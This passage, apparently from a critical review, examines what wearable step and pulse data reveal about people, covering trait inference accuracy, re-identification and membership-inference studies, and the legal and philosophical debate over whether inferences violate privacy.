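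An employer who dismissed the flagged women would be wrong about the pregnancy in 87% of cases. The flag is very weak evidence about any one of them, much too unreliable to justify a dismissal. It could still influence the decision, because an employer who wants to avoid paying for maternity leave loses little by dismissing a woman who isn't pregnant, and she bears most of the harm.

The employer may also have other evidence. If a colleague's remark has already raised the chance to 20%, the same flag raises it to about 66%, as long as the remark and the score are independent evidence.

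### What the score adds to age, sex and BMI

All these calculations assume that the published AUC is accurate. The baseline model, which used weekly averages plus age, sex and BMI, already had an AUC of 0.804 for pregnancy. At the same false alarm rate, it would find 94 of the 200 pregnancies, and 9% of its flags would be right. The more elaborate model therefore raises the share of correct flags from 9% to 13%, a much smaller gain than from 2% to 13%.

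The gains for past illnesses and current medicines were smaller still. Erturk and colleagues found that the behaviour model predicted 39 of 47 questionnaire answers better than the baseline, with a median AUC gain of 0.017. It did worse on the other eight, by a median of 0.008.

Schuetz and colleagues made a broader comparison with their OpenMHC data, using 32 outcomes: two demographic traits, twelve medical conditions and risks, eight vital signs and blood values, five measures of mental well-being, and five of sleep and lifestyle. They kept 30% of the participants for testing. Their baseline, a linear model, used age, sex, BMI, and the mean and spread of each of the 19 measurements. They compared it with seven other models, including XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and here used 495 hand-made features. They also rebuilt Apple's behaviour model and LSM-2, a Google model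 that learns by reconstructing hidden parts of a day's data.

The skill score summarises the results as the average proportion by which a model reduces the baseline's distance from a perfect result. For age, XGBoost's predictions had a correlation of 0.587 with the true values, against 0.284 for the baseline, so the distance from a perfect correlation of 1 fell from 0.716 to 0.413, a ratio of 0.58. For sex, the ratio was 0.48. The geometric mean of the two ratios is 0.53, so the skill score is 1 − 0.53, or 47%.

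No model beat the baseline at predicting medical conditions. LSM-2 came closest at −1.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6% to +3%, so it may have matched the baseline but is unlikely to have beaten it by much. Results for single conditions vary more. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision, the chance that a flag is right, over all thresholds from strict to lenient. Random guessing scores roughly the condition's base rate.

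| Trait | Base rate | Linear baseline | XGBoost | LSM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male sex | 79.0% | 0.876 | 0.940 | 0.931 |
| Treated for high blood pressure | 27.0% | 0.578 | 0.504 | 0.451 |
| Sleep disorder | 15.7% | 0.269 | 0.282 | 0.343 |
| Any cardiovascular disease | 11.2% | 0.367 | 0.306 | 0.270 |
| Diabetes | 6.4% | 0.127 | 0.088 | 0.137 |
| Coronary artery disease | 4.2% | 0.137 | 0.072 | 0.116 |
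| Atrial fibrillation | 2.0% | 0.099 | 0.028 | 0.037 |
| Heart failure | 0.7% | 0.035 | 0.018 | 0.088 |

The baseline's 0.876 for sex is less impressive than it looks because guessing would score about 0.79. LSM-2's apparently good result on heart failure is uncertain because the test group contained only about eight cases, and the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.36. Sleep disorders are the most convincing exception to the general result.

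The baseline had different inputs for different outcomes, so the comparison does not show that wearables reveal demographics but nothing about disease. When predicting a disease, the baseline received the person's age, sex and BMI, which the other models did not. When predicting age or sex, it received only the averages and spreads from the wearable. The medical result therefore means that a model using sensor data alone did no better than a simple model that also had the person's age, sex and BMI. Nobody tested how much the advanced models would add if they had those facts too, which an insurer would want to know.

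A model can score far above the baseline and still be imprecise about any one person. The participants' ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, and with a correlation of 0.587 between predicted and actual age, predictions are still typically off by about 12 years.

Testing a model on people of similar age can also show whether it has detected a disease or merely the patient's age. Erturk and colleagues did this for heart failure. Across all ages, Apple's pulse model scored 0.865 and the behaviour model 0.858. Among people aged 34 to 46, the pulse model scored 0.855 and the behaviour model 0.763. Among those aged 33 or under, the scores were 0.751 and 0.618. Much of the behaviour model's overall score probably came from recognising older people, while the pulse model detected something closer to the illness. Only about 58 people in the middle group had heart failure, so the exact figures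 are uncertain. With a condition that rare, only about 4% of the people flagged by the pulse model would have it if the model also flagged 10% of healthy people.

In the OpenMHC tests, Schuetz and colleagues gave a week of summary statistics to two general-purpose chatbots, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro's age estimates correlated much more weakly with true age than XGBoost's did for the same people (0.16 versus 0.66). The researchers allowed both chatbots very little reasoning, so this is weak evidence about what later chatbots can do.

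### Whether the answer was already in the data

Label leakage occurs when a model's inputs already contain the answer in some form, as the behaviour model's inputs do for age and sex. Erturk and colleagues acknowledge "some potential for label leakage" but consider it acceptable because they did not intend to deploy these predictions and used them mainly to check the quality of the embeddings.

Calories burned at rest, one of the model's 27 inputs, can leak a person's sex. A common formula, the Mifflin-St Jeor equation, starts from weight, height and age, then adds 5 kilocalories a day for a man or subtracts 161 for a woman. Anyone who sees the result and the person's weight has a strong clue to their sex. It is unclear whether this input mattered, because a probe could recover only 35% of its variation from the embedding. VO2max, which the embedding preserves much better, may have contributed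 more.

The AUC of 0.999 is therefore poor evidence that a person's sex can be inferred from behaviour alone. A fair test would retrain the model without any input whose formula uses age or sex. The pulse model scored 0.997 without such inputs, so an Apple Watch almost certainly records enough to infer sex. An app that receives only steps and walking speed might be considerably less accurate.

Leakage still reveals information about the wearer, but only what they entered during set-up. If a woman had registered as a man, the model might well predict that she is a man.

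A model can also score well on an outcome because that outcome is calculated from traits the model can infer. One of the twelve medical outcomes in OpenMHC is the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which a formula calculates from age, sex, cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking and a few other facts. A model that infers age will partly predict this risk without detecting anything about the heart. Schuetz and colleagues withheld age, sex and BMI from the baseline for this outcome, but the advanced models could still infer them.

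### Where researchers drew the line

Because Spathis and colleagues split BMI at the median, Step2Heart's AUC of 0.69 measures how well it separates people in the higher-BMI half of the group from those in the lower half, not how well it identifies obesity. If scores are normally distributed, this AUC means about 64 people in 100 are placed in the correct half, compared with 50 by chance. The researchers warn that predictions like theirs could be used for exclusionary insurance or unfair credit scoring. At that accuracy, an insurer would put more than a third of its customers in the wrong half.

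How researchers divide people into groups can change a score considerably, even if the model stays the same. If a model's age estimates had a standard error of 10 years and it were tested on people spread evenly between 35 and 65, it would separate those over 50 from those under 50 with an AUC of about 0.83. If the researchers left out everyone between 40 and 60, the same model would score about 0.96. Step2Heart split people at the median and left nobody out, which partly explains its low scores for age and BMI.

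Medical thresholds have a similar effect. In Apple's diabetes test, 26.5% of the blood results fell in the prediabetes range, and the researchers counted these as negative. A person just under the diabetes threshold therefore counted the same as someone with normal blood sugar.

The name of an outcome can also be misleading. In OpenMHC, "sleep duration" is how much sleep participants say they need. "Hypertension" means that someone is being treated for it, so a model might detect the effects of the medicine. When participants answered the question about sleep disorders again, on average 35 weeks later, 8% gave a different answer. Some will have received a diagnosis in between, but others must have been wrong at least once.

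### Other devices and other people

Erturk and colleagues write that they cannot say how well their model would perform on data from other manufacturers' devices. One reason for caution is that brands can use the same name for different measurements. Apple calculates heart rate variability as the standard deviation of the intervals between beats, while several other companies use the change from each interval to the next. Values from one measure would be the wrong inputs for a model trained on the other.

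Schuetz and colleagues did not test this when they rebuilt Apple's model for OpenMHC, because they trained their version from scratch. They also had only 2% to 3% as much data as Apple, and all of it came through Apple's health records.

Even if an AUC stays the same in a new population, a flag can be correct less often if the condition is rarer there. In the diabetes test, 20.3% of the blood results were in the diabetic range, probably in part because doctors order the blood test for people they already suspect of having the disease. With an AUC of 0.829 and a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of people without diabetes, a flag would be right 57% of the time in that group. Among all of Apple's participants, 6.7% said they had diabetes, and at that rate a flag would be right 27% of the time.

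Published scores also describe only the people the model could score. Apple's researchers used weeks with at least five days of wear, from participants who had at least five such weeks. Only 5,941 of the 11,894 people in OpenMHC had even one day that met its standard for wear and signal quality. The rebuilt Apple model requires a well-recorded week, which was missing for 63% of the test predictions, so the researchers substituted the baseline's prediction. Traits are easier to predict for people who wear their watches regularly. LSM-2's skill score for demographics was 60% among participants with a well-recorded week, compared with 41% for everyone.

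A prediction score also depends on how detailed the data is. When Schuetz and colleagues trained LSM-2 on hourly totals instead of minute-by-minute data from the same participants, its skill score for demographics fell from 40% to 22%. A company that receives hourly summaries may therefore infer much less than a published score for minute-by-minute data suggests.

Finally, a model may predict a trait from features of the study instead of signals from the body. Men made up 85% of the participants whose first survey dates from 2015, but only 65% of those from 2018. If older phones leave some trace in the data, a model could use it to improve its guesses about sex. Schuetz and colleagues did not test for such shortcuts, which would not help in a group who all joined in the same year with the same phone.

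## Recognising the same person in different datasets

A week of wrist recordings still reflects the wearer's gait, daily routine and pulse after the name is deleted. Someone who has another recording of the same person can try to match the two and, if they succeed, combine everything the two datasets contain about that person.

Suppose a clinic publishes wrist recordings of people trying to give up smoking, without their names, and an employer has recordings of its own staff from a fitness scheme. Linkage means establishing that two recordings, one from each dataset, come from the same person. This is re-identification if one of the recordings has a name attached, as the employer's do. Many papers use "re-identification" whether or not there is a name. Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues point out in *Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense of security?* (2023),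 a systematic review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, that a match between two nameless recordings does not identify anybody.

Trait inference doesn't require matching a person across datasets, since the employer could run a smoking classifier on its own recordings. Membership inference targets a trained model instead of a dataset, and tries to establish whether the model was trained on a given person's data. If the clinic released only a model, and the employer could tell that it was trained on Anna's data, the employer would know that Anna had been a patient.

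### From two recordings to a match

Saleheen, Ullah and colleagues (2021), in *WristPrint*, carried out such an attack on accelerometer data. Their recordings came from 353 employees in a range of jobs, who wore a wristband for ten weeks while it measured acceleration 25 times a second. The unnamed dataset held recordings from 226 of them. The simulated attacker also had a separate, named recording from each of the 353, and had to work out whether that person was in the unnamed dataset and, if so, which recording was theirs. The attack has four steps:

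1. The attacker cuts the unnamed recordings into 20-second segments and trains a neural network to tell the 226 people apart.
2. The attacker cuts the named recording into segments too. For each segment, the network gives every candidate a probability, which serves as the similarity score.
3. The attacker averages each candidate's scores over all the segments.
4. The candidate with the highest average is the match, provided that the average exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the answer is "not present".

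Averaging scores across segments corrects many errors. Suppose candidate 17 scores 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 on three segments, and candidate 40 scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Candidate 40 scores higher on the second segment, but candidate 17 has the higher average, 0.50 compared with 0.33.

With an hour of walking data, the attack found the right recording for 94% of the people in the dataset and wrongly matched 1.75% of those who weren't. Exercise was the most revealing activity. Six minutes of it identified people about as well as 40 minutes of walking, while eight hours of sitting still did about as well as 30 minutes of walking.

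The study's best-known figure is a 96% risk of re-identification from one day of data. Saleheen and colleagues define the risk as:

risk = (share of people in the dataset × rate of correct matches) + (share not in it × rate of correct "not present" answers)

In the WristPrint experiment, 64% of the people were in the dataset. The accuracy for an hour of walking is a weighted average of the accuracy for people in the dataset and the accuracy for people absent from it: 0.64 × 0.94 + 0.36 × 0.9825, or about 0.96. The figure for a day is the same kind of average, and it assumes that ten hours of wear are equivalent to 150 minutes of walking. *Sharing digital health data responsibly* (Nebeker, Samiei and Kumar, 2026) describes the figure for a day as 96% accuracy in re-identifying individuals, even though Kumar worked on WristPrint. Part of that figure is accuracy in recognising that somebody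 is absent.

Outside the experiment, most of the people an attacker searched for would not be in the dataset. Suppose an insurer searches it for 100,000 customers, 100 of whom took part in the study. At the rates for an hour of walking, the insurer would correctly match 94 of the 100, but it would also match about 1,750 customers who did not take part, so only about 5% of its matches would be right. The formula would still put the risk at 98%, because it also counts every customer whom the insurer correctly reports as absent. An attacker who already knows that a colleague took part, perhaps from seeing the wristband, only has to choose among 226 recordings.

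The attack may recognise the wristband as well as the person. Saleheen and colleagues cite earlier work that recognised 53% of a set of devices from small calibration errors in their accelerometers. Such errors could have helped the attack if each employee kept the same wristband for the ten weeks, but they probably weren't the main clue, since they would show up just as well when the wearer sat still. Nobody has tested how well the attack works after a change of device, a pregnancy or an injury. Saleheen and colleagues leave this to future research.

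### A description instead of a recording

An attacker without a second recording of someone can sometimes use a physical description instead. *What your Fitbit Says about You* (Kazlouski, Marchioro and Markatos, 2022) used daily steps, distance and calories to infer three traits: sex, whether the wearer was taller than 177.6 cm, and whether their BMI was above 25. The models were trained on other public Fitbit data and tested on a dataset of 16 people. The 15 people whose weight was available fall into six groups based on their true traits.

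| Sex | Height | BMI | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | over 177.6 cm | over 25 | 6 |
| Male | over 177.6 cm | under 25 | 4 |
| Female | under 177.6 cm | under 25 | 2 |
| Male | under 177.6 cm | over 25 | 1 |
| Male | under 177.6 cm | under 25 | 1 |
| Female | over 177.6 cm | under 25 | 1 |

If an attacker knows that a tall woman with a BMI under 25 took part, only one recording matches her, so the attacker can read months of her data. For a tall man with a BMI over 25, six recordings match, so a guess has a one in six chance of being right.

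Three of the 15 people have a unique combination of traits, but this count assumes that every inference is correct. The height model misclassified one of the four shorter people. Whichever one it was, the attacker would lose one of the three certain matches, because the error would either move a man out of a group where he was the only member or add a second woman to the tall woman's group.

Three yes-or-no traits divide people into at most eight groups. In a dataset of 10,000 people, the average group would have at least 1,250 members, so the attacker would need much more detail to identify one person. The inferences were also easier than they look, because Fitbit calculates distance and calories partly from personal details the user enters.

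The study's headline success rate of 93.5% comes from a second attack on the same 16 people, which does use reference recordings. Kazlouski and colleagues had 80 to 152 days of data for each person. They trained a network on hourly steps, distance, calories and heart rate from four fifths of the days, then had it assign each remaining day to one of the 16 people. They attribute the network's success to people's daily routines. However, hourly calories alone gave a success rate above 80%, and the calories a Fitbit reports for a sleeping person are close to a constant calculated from the user's profile. The network may therefore have recognised people by their profiles as much as by their routines.

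### How much the movement itself contributes

Na, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, studied a far larger group of 14,451 adults and children from a US health survey, who wore an accelerometer on the hip for a week. They added up the intensity of movement over every 20 minutes, then tried to match each person's Thursday and Friday records to their Monday to Wednesday records. Both sets of records also included the person's age, sex, education, household income, ethnicity and country of birth. The table gives their best results for the 4,720 adults surveyed in 2003 and 2004.

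| What the attacker used | Adults matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Movement only | 5.9% |
| Movement, age and sex | 32.0% |
| The six facts only | about 81% |
| Movement and the six facts | 94.9% |

Movement alone matched about 280 people, whereas guessing would match one. Even 20-minute totals from a hip sensor evidently contain some information that helps identify a person, but far too little to explain the 94.9% on its own. The six facts contributed most to the matching because few people share all six. Movement then identified the right person in most of the remaining cases, where the attacker had only a few candidates left.

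Publishing less detailed movement data would have protected these people very little. With the six facts and a single movement total per day, the attacker still matched 87% of them. But withholding four of the facts cut the success rate from 94.9% to 32.0%.

The test made the attacker's task easier in other ways. Both sets of records came from the same week, and everyone in one set was also in the other. When Na and colleagues put a fifth of the people only in the first set and another fifth only in the second, the success rate fell to 90.5%, counting correct "no match" answers as successes. They expect it to fall substantially as the overlap shrinks further.

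### Small pools flatter the attacker

Chikwetu and colleagues reviewed 72 studies that recognised people from wearable sensors. Of the 57 that reported the share of people identified correctly, 53 put it between 86% and 100%. In studies that gave a minimum length of recording, it ranged from one second to five minutes. In one experiment, ten seconds of wrist movement was enough to identify all 30 people.

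However, 68 of the 72 studies had 73 participants or fewer, and the largest had 421. The review also included only studies that demonstrated recognition, which would have excluded failed attempts. The four larger studies had results consistent with those of the smaller ones, and Chikwetu and colleagues conclude that the risk may persist in bigger groups, but that nobody yet knows to what extent.

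Workout data show how much the size of the pool can matter. Desa, Suleiman and Yaqub (2023), in *Heart rate-based Identification of Users of IoT Wearables*, used 115,082 workouts that 304 people had recorded with a fitness app. They wanted devices to recognise their owners by pulse, but an attacker could use the same method. The table shows how often their main algorithm matched a workout to the right person.

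| People in the pool | Fewest workouts per person | Heart rate only | Heart rate, speed, altitude and distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 560 | 74.0% | 94.0% |
| 104 | 400 | 49.2% | 82.8% |
| 129 | 350 | 45.6% | 78.8% |
| 304 | 200 | 32.8% | 65.9% |

The decline is due partly to the larger pools and partly to their including people with fewer workouts for the algorithm to learn from. Even so, 32.8% is about 100 times what guessing would achieve among 304 people. The results in the last column probably depend on where people exercise as well as on their bodies, since someone who always runs the same hilly route can be recognised by the hills.

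Step counts identify people even less reliably. In *You Are How You Walk*, Surma, Rahman and colleagues (2023) used data from 997 people in a German city who wore a thigh sensor for seven days. They gave a neural network the step counts from two different days, in 15-second intervals, and had it judge whether both days belonged to the same person, which was true of half the pairs. The best AUC was 0.78. With that AUC, a search through all 997 people would on average rank about 220 strangers (22%) above the right person.

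Surma and colleagues also inferred traits from a whole week of steps, with an AUC of 0.78 for sex, 0.78 for being over or under 55, and 0.65 for education. An AUC of 0.78 is far more useful when there are two possible answers than when there are 997. The education result seems to come mainly from age, because older participants tended to have less education. A network trained only to recognise age predicted education with an AUC of 0.64.

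Saleheen and colleagues found the same effect of pool size in WristPrint. For sports, five minutes of recording was enough to identify people with 80% accuracy in a pool of ten, and larger pools required longer recordings. They also estimated, from the spread of the network's internal features, that walking could distinguish about 7 × 10¹⁶ people, far more than have ever lived. This estimate assumes that the features follow bell curves, and it is hard to reconcile with the measured errors. If walking could distinguish that many people, a stranger would almost never be mistaken for one of 226 people, but 1.75% of strangers were, with an hour of walking data.

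In all these experiments, the researchers gave the attacker reference data and knew the right answers. A real attacker has to obtain a named recording or a good description. Chikwetu and colleagues write that people have long dismissed re-identification because attackers seemed unlikely to get such data, but that companies increasingly share data with each other. An employer or insurer with a fitness scheme may already have named recordings, and some Fitbit users share their daily figures online with friends or strangers.

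### Embeddings trained to recognise people

WristPrint's network learns to recognise a fixed list of people, so the attacker has to retrain it whenever the list changes. *Slice it up* (2023) criticises much of the earlier research for needing a separate model for each person, which is not feasible for large amounts of data, and instead compares slices of recordings directly. Embeddings from a foundation model also avoid retraining, even if the attacker adds another million people. The attacker computes an embedding for each recording and looks for the nearest one.

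Apple's pulse models may be especially suitable for recognising the same person in different datasets, because their contrastive training consists of matching separate minutes of data from the same person. The loss function in WristPrint has the same purpose. Such training preserves constant traits, which could also make two recordings from different months easy to match.

As of December 2026, no published study is known to have measured the risk that a movement or PPG foundation model could be used to recognise the same person in different datasets. Apple matched recordings from its two sensors with 99.2% success, but both recordings came from the same minute, so this result doesn't measure that risk.

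The closest evidence comes from other signals. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026) examines embeddings of brain waves recorded through the scalp (EEG). It reports strong linkage when the attacker already has reference recordings of the candidates, but makes no such claim for people outside that reference set. A company that stores embeddings for its registered users has such a set.

Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI*, tested five models on brain scans of 150 people taken over several years. For each scan, they checked whether the other scan with the most similar embedding came from the same person. They also trained a classifier to infer sex from the embeddings and scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy for men and for women. Random guessing would score about 0.7% on matching and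 50% on sex.

| Model | What its training rewarded | Same person found | Sex inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | Grouping brains of similar anatomy and age | 92.1% | 67.7% |
| DINO-ViT | Matching views of the same photograph | 82.4% | 78.9% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | Matching altered copies of the same scan | 66.5% | 70.1% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | Matching altered copies of the same scan | 57.6% | 90.9% |
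| SAM-Med3D | Outlining organs | 13.9% | 86.3% |

Four of these five models matched different scans of the same person more often than not, although none was trained to do so. This makes it more plausible that Apple's models, which did learn to match people, would link recordings well. The evidence is only indirect, because a brain's anatomy changes far less from day to day than a pulse does. The five models also differ in design, training data and how the scans were prepared, so the table cannot show which kind of training is safest.

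Of the five models, AnatCL was the best at linking records of the same person, but its embeddings revealed the least about sex. This is possible because picking one person out of 150 takes the equivalent of about seven yes-or-no distinctions, and sex supplies only one. A hospital that tested its embeddings only for sex would have chosen AnatCL as the safest model. An attacker could then have used AnatCL's embeddings to find a patient's named scan and read the patient's sex from the file.

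### Whose data trained a model

Models often make smaller errors on the examples they learned from, and membership inference uses this to guess whether a recording was in the training data. Taleb, Laurent and Gazeau (2026), in *Uncovering Memorization in Time-Series Imputation Models*, attacked models that fill gaps in a series of measurements. The attacker hides part of a recording, then has the target model and a reference model reconstruct it. The reference model is of similar quality but never saw the recording. If the target's error is 2 and the reference model's error is 5, the ratio is 0.4. A ratio that low suggests that the target model was trained on the recording. The reference model is necessary because some recordings are easy for any model to reconstruct.

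Taleb and colleagues tested their attack on energy-meter readings. A similar attack might work on the wearable models that also learn by reconstructing hidden parts of a recording, but this would need to be tested separately.

*Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) reports that models trained on unlabelled ECGs can reveal whose recordings were used in training. Giving outsiders only a numerical score did not reliably prevent this when the score closely matched the model's training objective. Leakage was strongest for small groups and for groups recruited at a single institution.

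Taking part often reveals the most about people in those groups. Someone known to be among a few hundred patients of a heart clinic probably has a heart problem, whereas being one of the 141,207 people whose recordings trained Apple's pulse model reveals little more than that a person owns an Apple Watch and joined a study.

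## When an inference violates privacy

Suppose a woman lets a fitness app read her steps and pulse so that it can plan her training. The company behind the app later fits a probe to the same recordings and estimates that she is pregnant. Nobody stole or leaked anything, and she had agreed to share the data. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether the company has violated her privacy. The argument that it has runs as follows:

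1. People have a claim to control certain facts about themselves, such as whether they are pregnant.
2. A model can produce such a fact from data that a person shared for another purpose.
3. Consent to share the data is not consent to the inference.
4. So the inference can wrong the person even if nobody stole or disclosed anything.

### Control over facts about oneself

People form beliefs about one another all the time. A colleague who sees a woman turn down wine at two dinners may guess that she is pregnant, and it would be odd to give the woman a right to prevent the guess. If people could control personal facts about themselves, they could also withhold a lot of useful information, such as the credentials clients expect to see from a lawyer or the financial details landlords expect from a tenant.

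Both examples come from Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019). In response to them, she defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information instead of as control over it. Her theory is called contextual integrity, and even a critique, *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, describes it as perhaps the dominant one among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science.

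In this theory, social life consists of contexts such as healthcare, education and work. Each has its own purposes and its own norms about who may pass what information to whom. A full description of a flow specifies the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the condition under which it passes. Consent is one such condition, and others include confidentiality, reciprocity and a judge's warrant. The table compares what the woman agreed to with what would happen if the company sold its estimate to her employer.

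| | What she agreed to | The sale |
|---|---|---|
| Person concerned | The wearer | The wearer |
| Sender | The wearer | The app company |
| Recipient | The app company | Her employer |
| Type of information | Steps and pulse | Pregnancy |
| Condition | Her consent, for a training plan | Payment, without her knowledge |

A change like this counts against the new practice, but Nissenbaum thinks the practice can still be justified, because some new flows of information are beneficial. She presumes in favour of the established norm, then compares the old and new practices by the interests they affect, by ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the context. In healthcare, for example, patients who fear that their records will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which endangers their own health and sometimes other people's.

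On this account, the woman has a claim that an employer should not receive certain facts about her in certain ways, but she has no right to control what others believe about her. This narrower claim is easier to defend than a general right of control, and it is enough for the argument.

The theory is harder to apply to an estimate that the company makes and keeps to itself, because no information has passed to anyone new. Nissenbaum reports that Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who has worked with her, wants to add use as a sixth element, and that she is increasingly persuaded. She also concedes a problem with raw sensor data. Her norms apply to information that has meaning in a context, such as a diagnosis or a grade. The output of a motion detector appears to have no such meaning, so the norms do not cover it. Accelerometer readings are the same kind of data.

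### What a model can really produce

Models can infer sex and age from movement and pulse, and pregnancy with less certainty. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) object to concluding from results like these that AI can infer "everything from everything". They argue that many impressive inferences rest on "conceptual overfitting", in which developers link a complicated trait to whatever data they can easily get, then treat high accuracy as proof that the model has found the trait.

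One of their examples is a 2016 experiment in which Olsen and Torresen inferred emotions from a phone's accelerometer. They used the readings to identify a type of movement, such as walking, and then used the movement to infer the emotion that participants had reported in a questionnaire. Errors can add up across the two steps. If the first step is right 90% of the time and the second 80%, and their errors are independent, both are right only 72% of the time.

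This criticism makes the claim that a model can produce private facts doubtful for some traits but not for others. Age is a plain number, and Apple's researchers checked diabetes against blood tests, but their label for depression was a participant's answer about past diagnoses. The personality study relied entirely on a questionnaire. Doubt about an inference does little to protect the wearer, since a company may act on a wrong inference as readily as on a correct one.

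How much models can infer also matters for regulation, because many privacy laws give extra protection to sensitive categories of data such as health. Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, considers this approach unworkable. If step counts can reveal a pregnancy, they are arguably health data, and by the same reasoning nearly all personal data becomes sensitive. He would instead base legal protections on harm and risk, in proportion to the danger from collecting, using or transferring the data.

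Engelmann and Nissenbaum reply that exaggerated claims about AI don't justify discarding the categories, though they agree that the type of data alone cannot settle the matter. The two views differ less in practice than in theory. Under either view, a week of step counts may need little protection when used for a training plan, but a great deal once an employer has it.

### What consent covers

In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (2024), the philosopher Jakob Mainz argues that an inference does not need consent of its own. His Inference Principle holds that someone who obtains information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. On this view, once the woman has given up her privacy claim over her steps, she has no such claim against conclusions drawn from them. Mainz is arguing against Rumbold and Wilson, who think people can make information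 public and still keep a right to privacy over what others infer from it. He accepts that some inferences may violate privacy, and his principle does not cover a company that works from stolen recordings.

The principle explains why the colleague at dinner does nothing wrong. It is less convincing when people cannot know what they are revealing. A woman has a fair idea of what others may conclude when she turns down wine, but not when she shares a week of accelerometer data. The company may not know either, because somebody can fit a new probe to the same embeddings years later. Mühlhoff (2021), in *Predictive privacy*, argues that consent to collecting harmless-looking data is not consent to collecting a sensitive trait derived from it.

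Mainz could answer that the verdict depends on the word "legitimately". If the woman shared her steps only for a training plan, a company that uses them to detect pregnancy has broken its agreement with her. It makes little difference to her whether that is called a privacy violation or a broken promise, but the distinction matters a lot when the terms are broad. If they let the company analyse the data for any business purpose, it has broken no promise, and the Inference Principle leaves her without a privacy complaint.

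A company could ask for consent to each inference. Mühlhoff wants companies to tell users which sensitive traits they derive, but he says an insurer could easily evade such a rule by calling a customer's likelihood of cancer an "insurance risk coefficient", which sounds like an internal business figure. Nissenbaum makes a more basic objection that if privacy requires only notice and a chance to refuse, any practice is acceptable once the company has followed the procedure.

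Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* that European data protection law gives people some control over the data used in an analysis but very little over the conclusions. They propose a right that would require companies to justify high-risk inferences. These include inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation, and predictions or opinions that are hard to verify but are used in important decisions.

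Before drawing such inferences on a large scale, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for them, why the inferences are relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and reliable. The person concerned could then contest the result. A pregnancy test would settle a dispute about pregnancy, but no test today can show whether someone will develop heart disease within ten years. A wearer could contest that kind of prediction only by arguing that the data was irrelevant, unreliable or incomplete. Winning would not guarantee her a different decision, because Wachter and Mittelstadt want companies to keep their freedom to decide.

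### Whether the inference itself is the wrong

A critic can argue that the wrong lies in what someone does with the inference, even if the woman had a claim to keep her pregnancy to herself and never consented to the inference. An employer who refuses to promote her because she is pregnant discriminates against her, however he found out. Solove's approach supports this view, since under it the law would have no reason to regulate an inference that brings neither harm nor risk.

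Mühlhoff also started from consequences in his account of what he calls predictive privacy. By his 2021 definition, a violation occurs when someone predicts sensitive information about a person from many other people's data, against that person's will or without their knowledge, and the prediction leads to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom. The prediction need not be accurate, and no human has to learn anything, since software can raise a price automatically. Mühlhoff included the condition about decisions for practical reasons and left open whether a prediction that nobody acts on is also a violation. His shorter definition in *The Predictive Privacy Project* omits this condition.

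There is a good case for the shorter definition, at least when someone else learns the result. A pregnant woman normally chooses whom to tell and when, and an employer who infers that she is pregnant takes that choice from her, even if he treats her well. Keeping him from knowing also protects her in a way that a ban on discrimination cannot, because she would struggle to prove why she missed a promotion. These reasons support the view that an inference can wrong someone before any decision follows, but they give much weaker support to the view that the calculation wrongs her if nobody ever learns or uses the result.

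Mühlhoff goes further, arguing that it is generally wrong to treat people on the basis of predictions, even reasonable ones. A model produces probabilities, but a company that has to act usually picks one outcome and treats it as certain, a step he calls the prediction gap. For example, the company may treat a woman with a 13% chance of being pregnant as if she were pregnant. Mühlhoff's objection is too strict as a general rule, because doctors prescribe drugs for high blood pressure on the basis of predicted risk, and most patients are glad they do. The objection is more persuasive when the person did not ask for the prediction and somebody else profits from it.

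### The smoker who stayed out of the study

Many of these inferences require data from other people. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork gives the example of a medical study that finds smoking causes cancer, after which an insurer raises the premium of a woman it knows smokes. The study harms her whether or not she took part, because it would have reached the same conclusion without her. In Dwork's view, the study did not violate her privacy. The same idea underlies differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's record can affect a published result.

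In Dwork's example, the insurer already knows that the woman smokes, but an insurer with wearable data might infer it. Apple's pulse model could predict smoking because volunteers had shared both their pulse and their smoking habits. An insurer could apply such a model to a customer who has never told anyone that she smokes. The model could make a prediction about her even if she had stayed out of the study, but not if she withheld her own pulse data.

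Philosophers call such a situation a privacy dependency. Munch and Mainz, in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, examine whether the right to privacy should expand to cover it. In the best-known example, recounted in *Big Data Privacy in Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services* (2023), the American retailer Target discovered that a teenage girl was pregnant because her purchases resembled those of other pregnant customers. Mühlhoff explains that a retailer can label the training data for a model that predicts pregnancy by waiting until some customers buy baby products, then checking what they bought earlier. Even if the girl had told no one, Target could still have discovered her pregnancy by using data from customers she had never met.

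Specialists in data protection tend to treat predictions about people outside a dataset as a separate problem. For *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025), 13 experts on synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) considered whether meaningful attribute disclosure concerns only people in the dataset. Eleven agreed that it does, one disagreed and one was uncertain. The statement leaves predictions about outsiders to a broader ethical framework rather than declaring them harmless. Protecting only people in the dataset leaves a large gap, as *You Still See Me* (2024) points out, because developers can protect everyone in the training data and then apply the model to people who were never in it.

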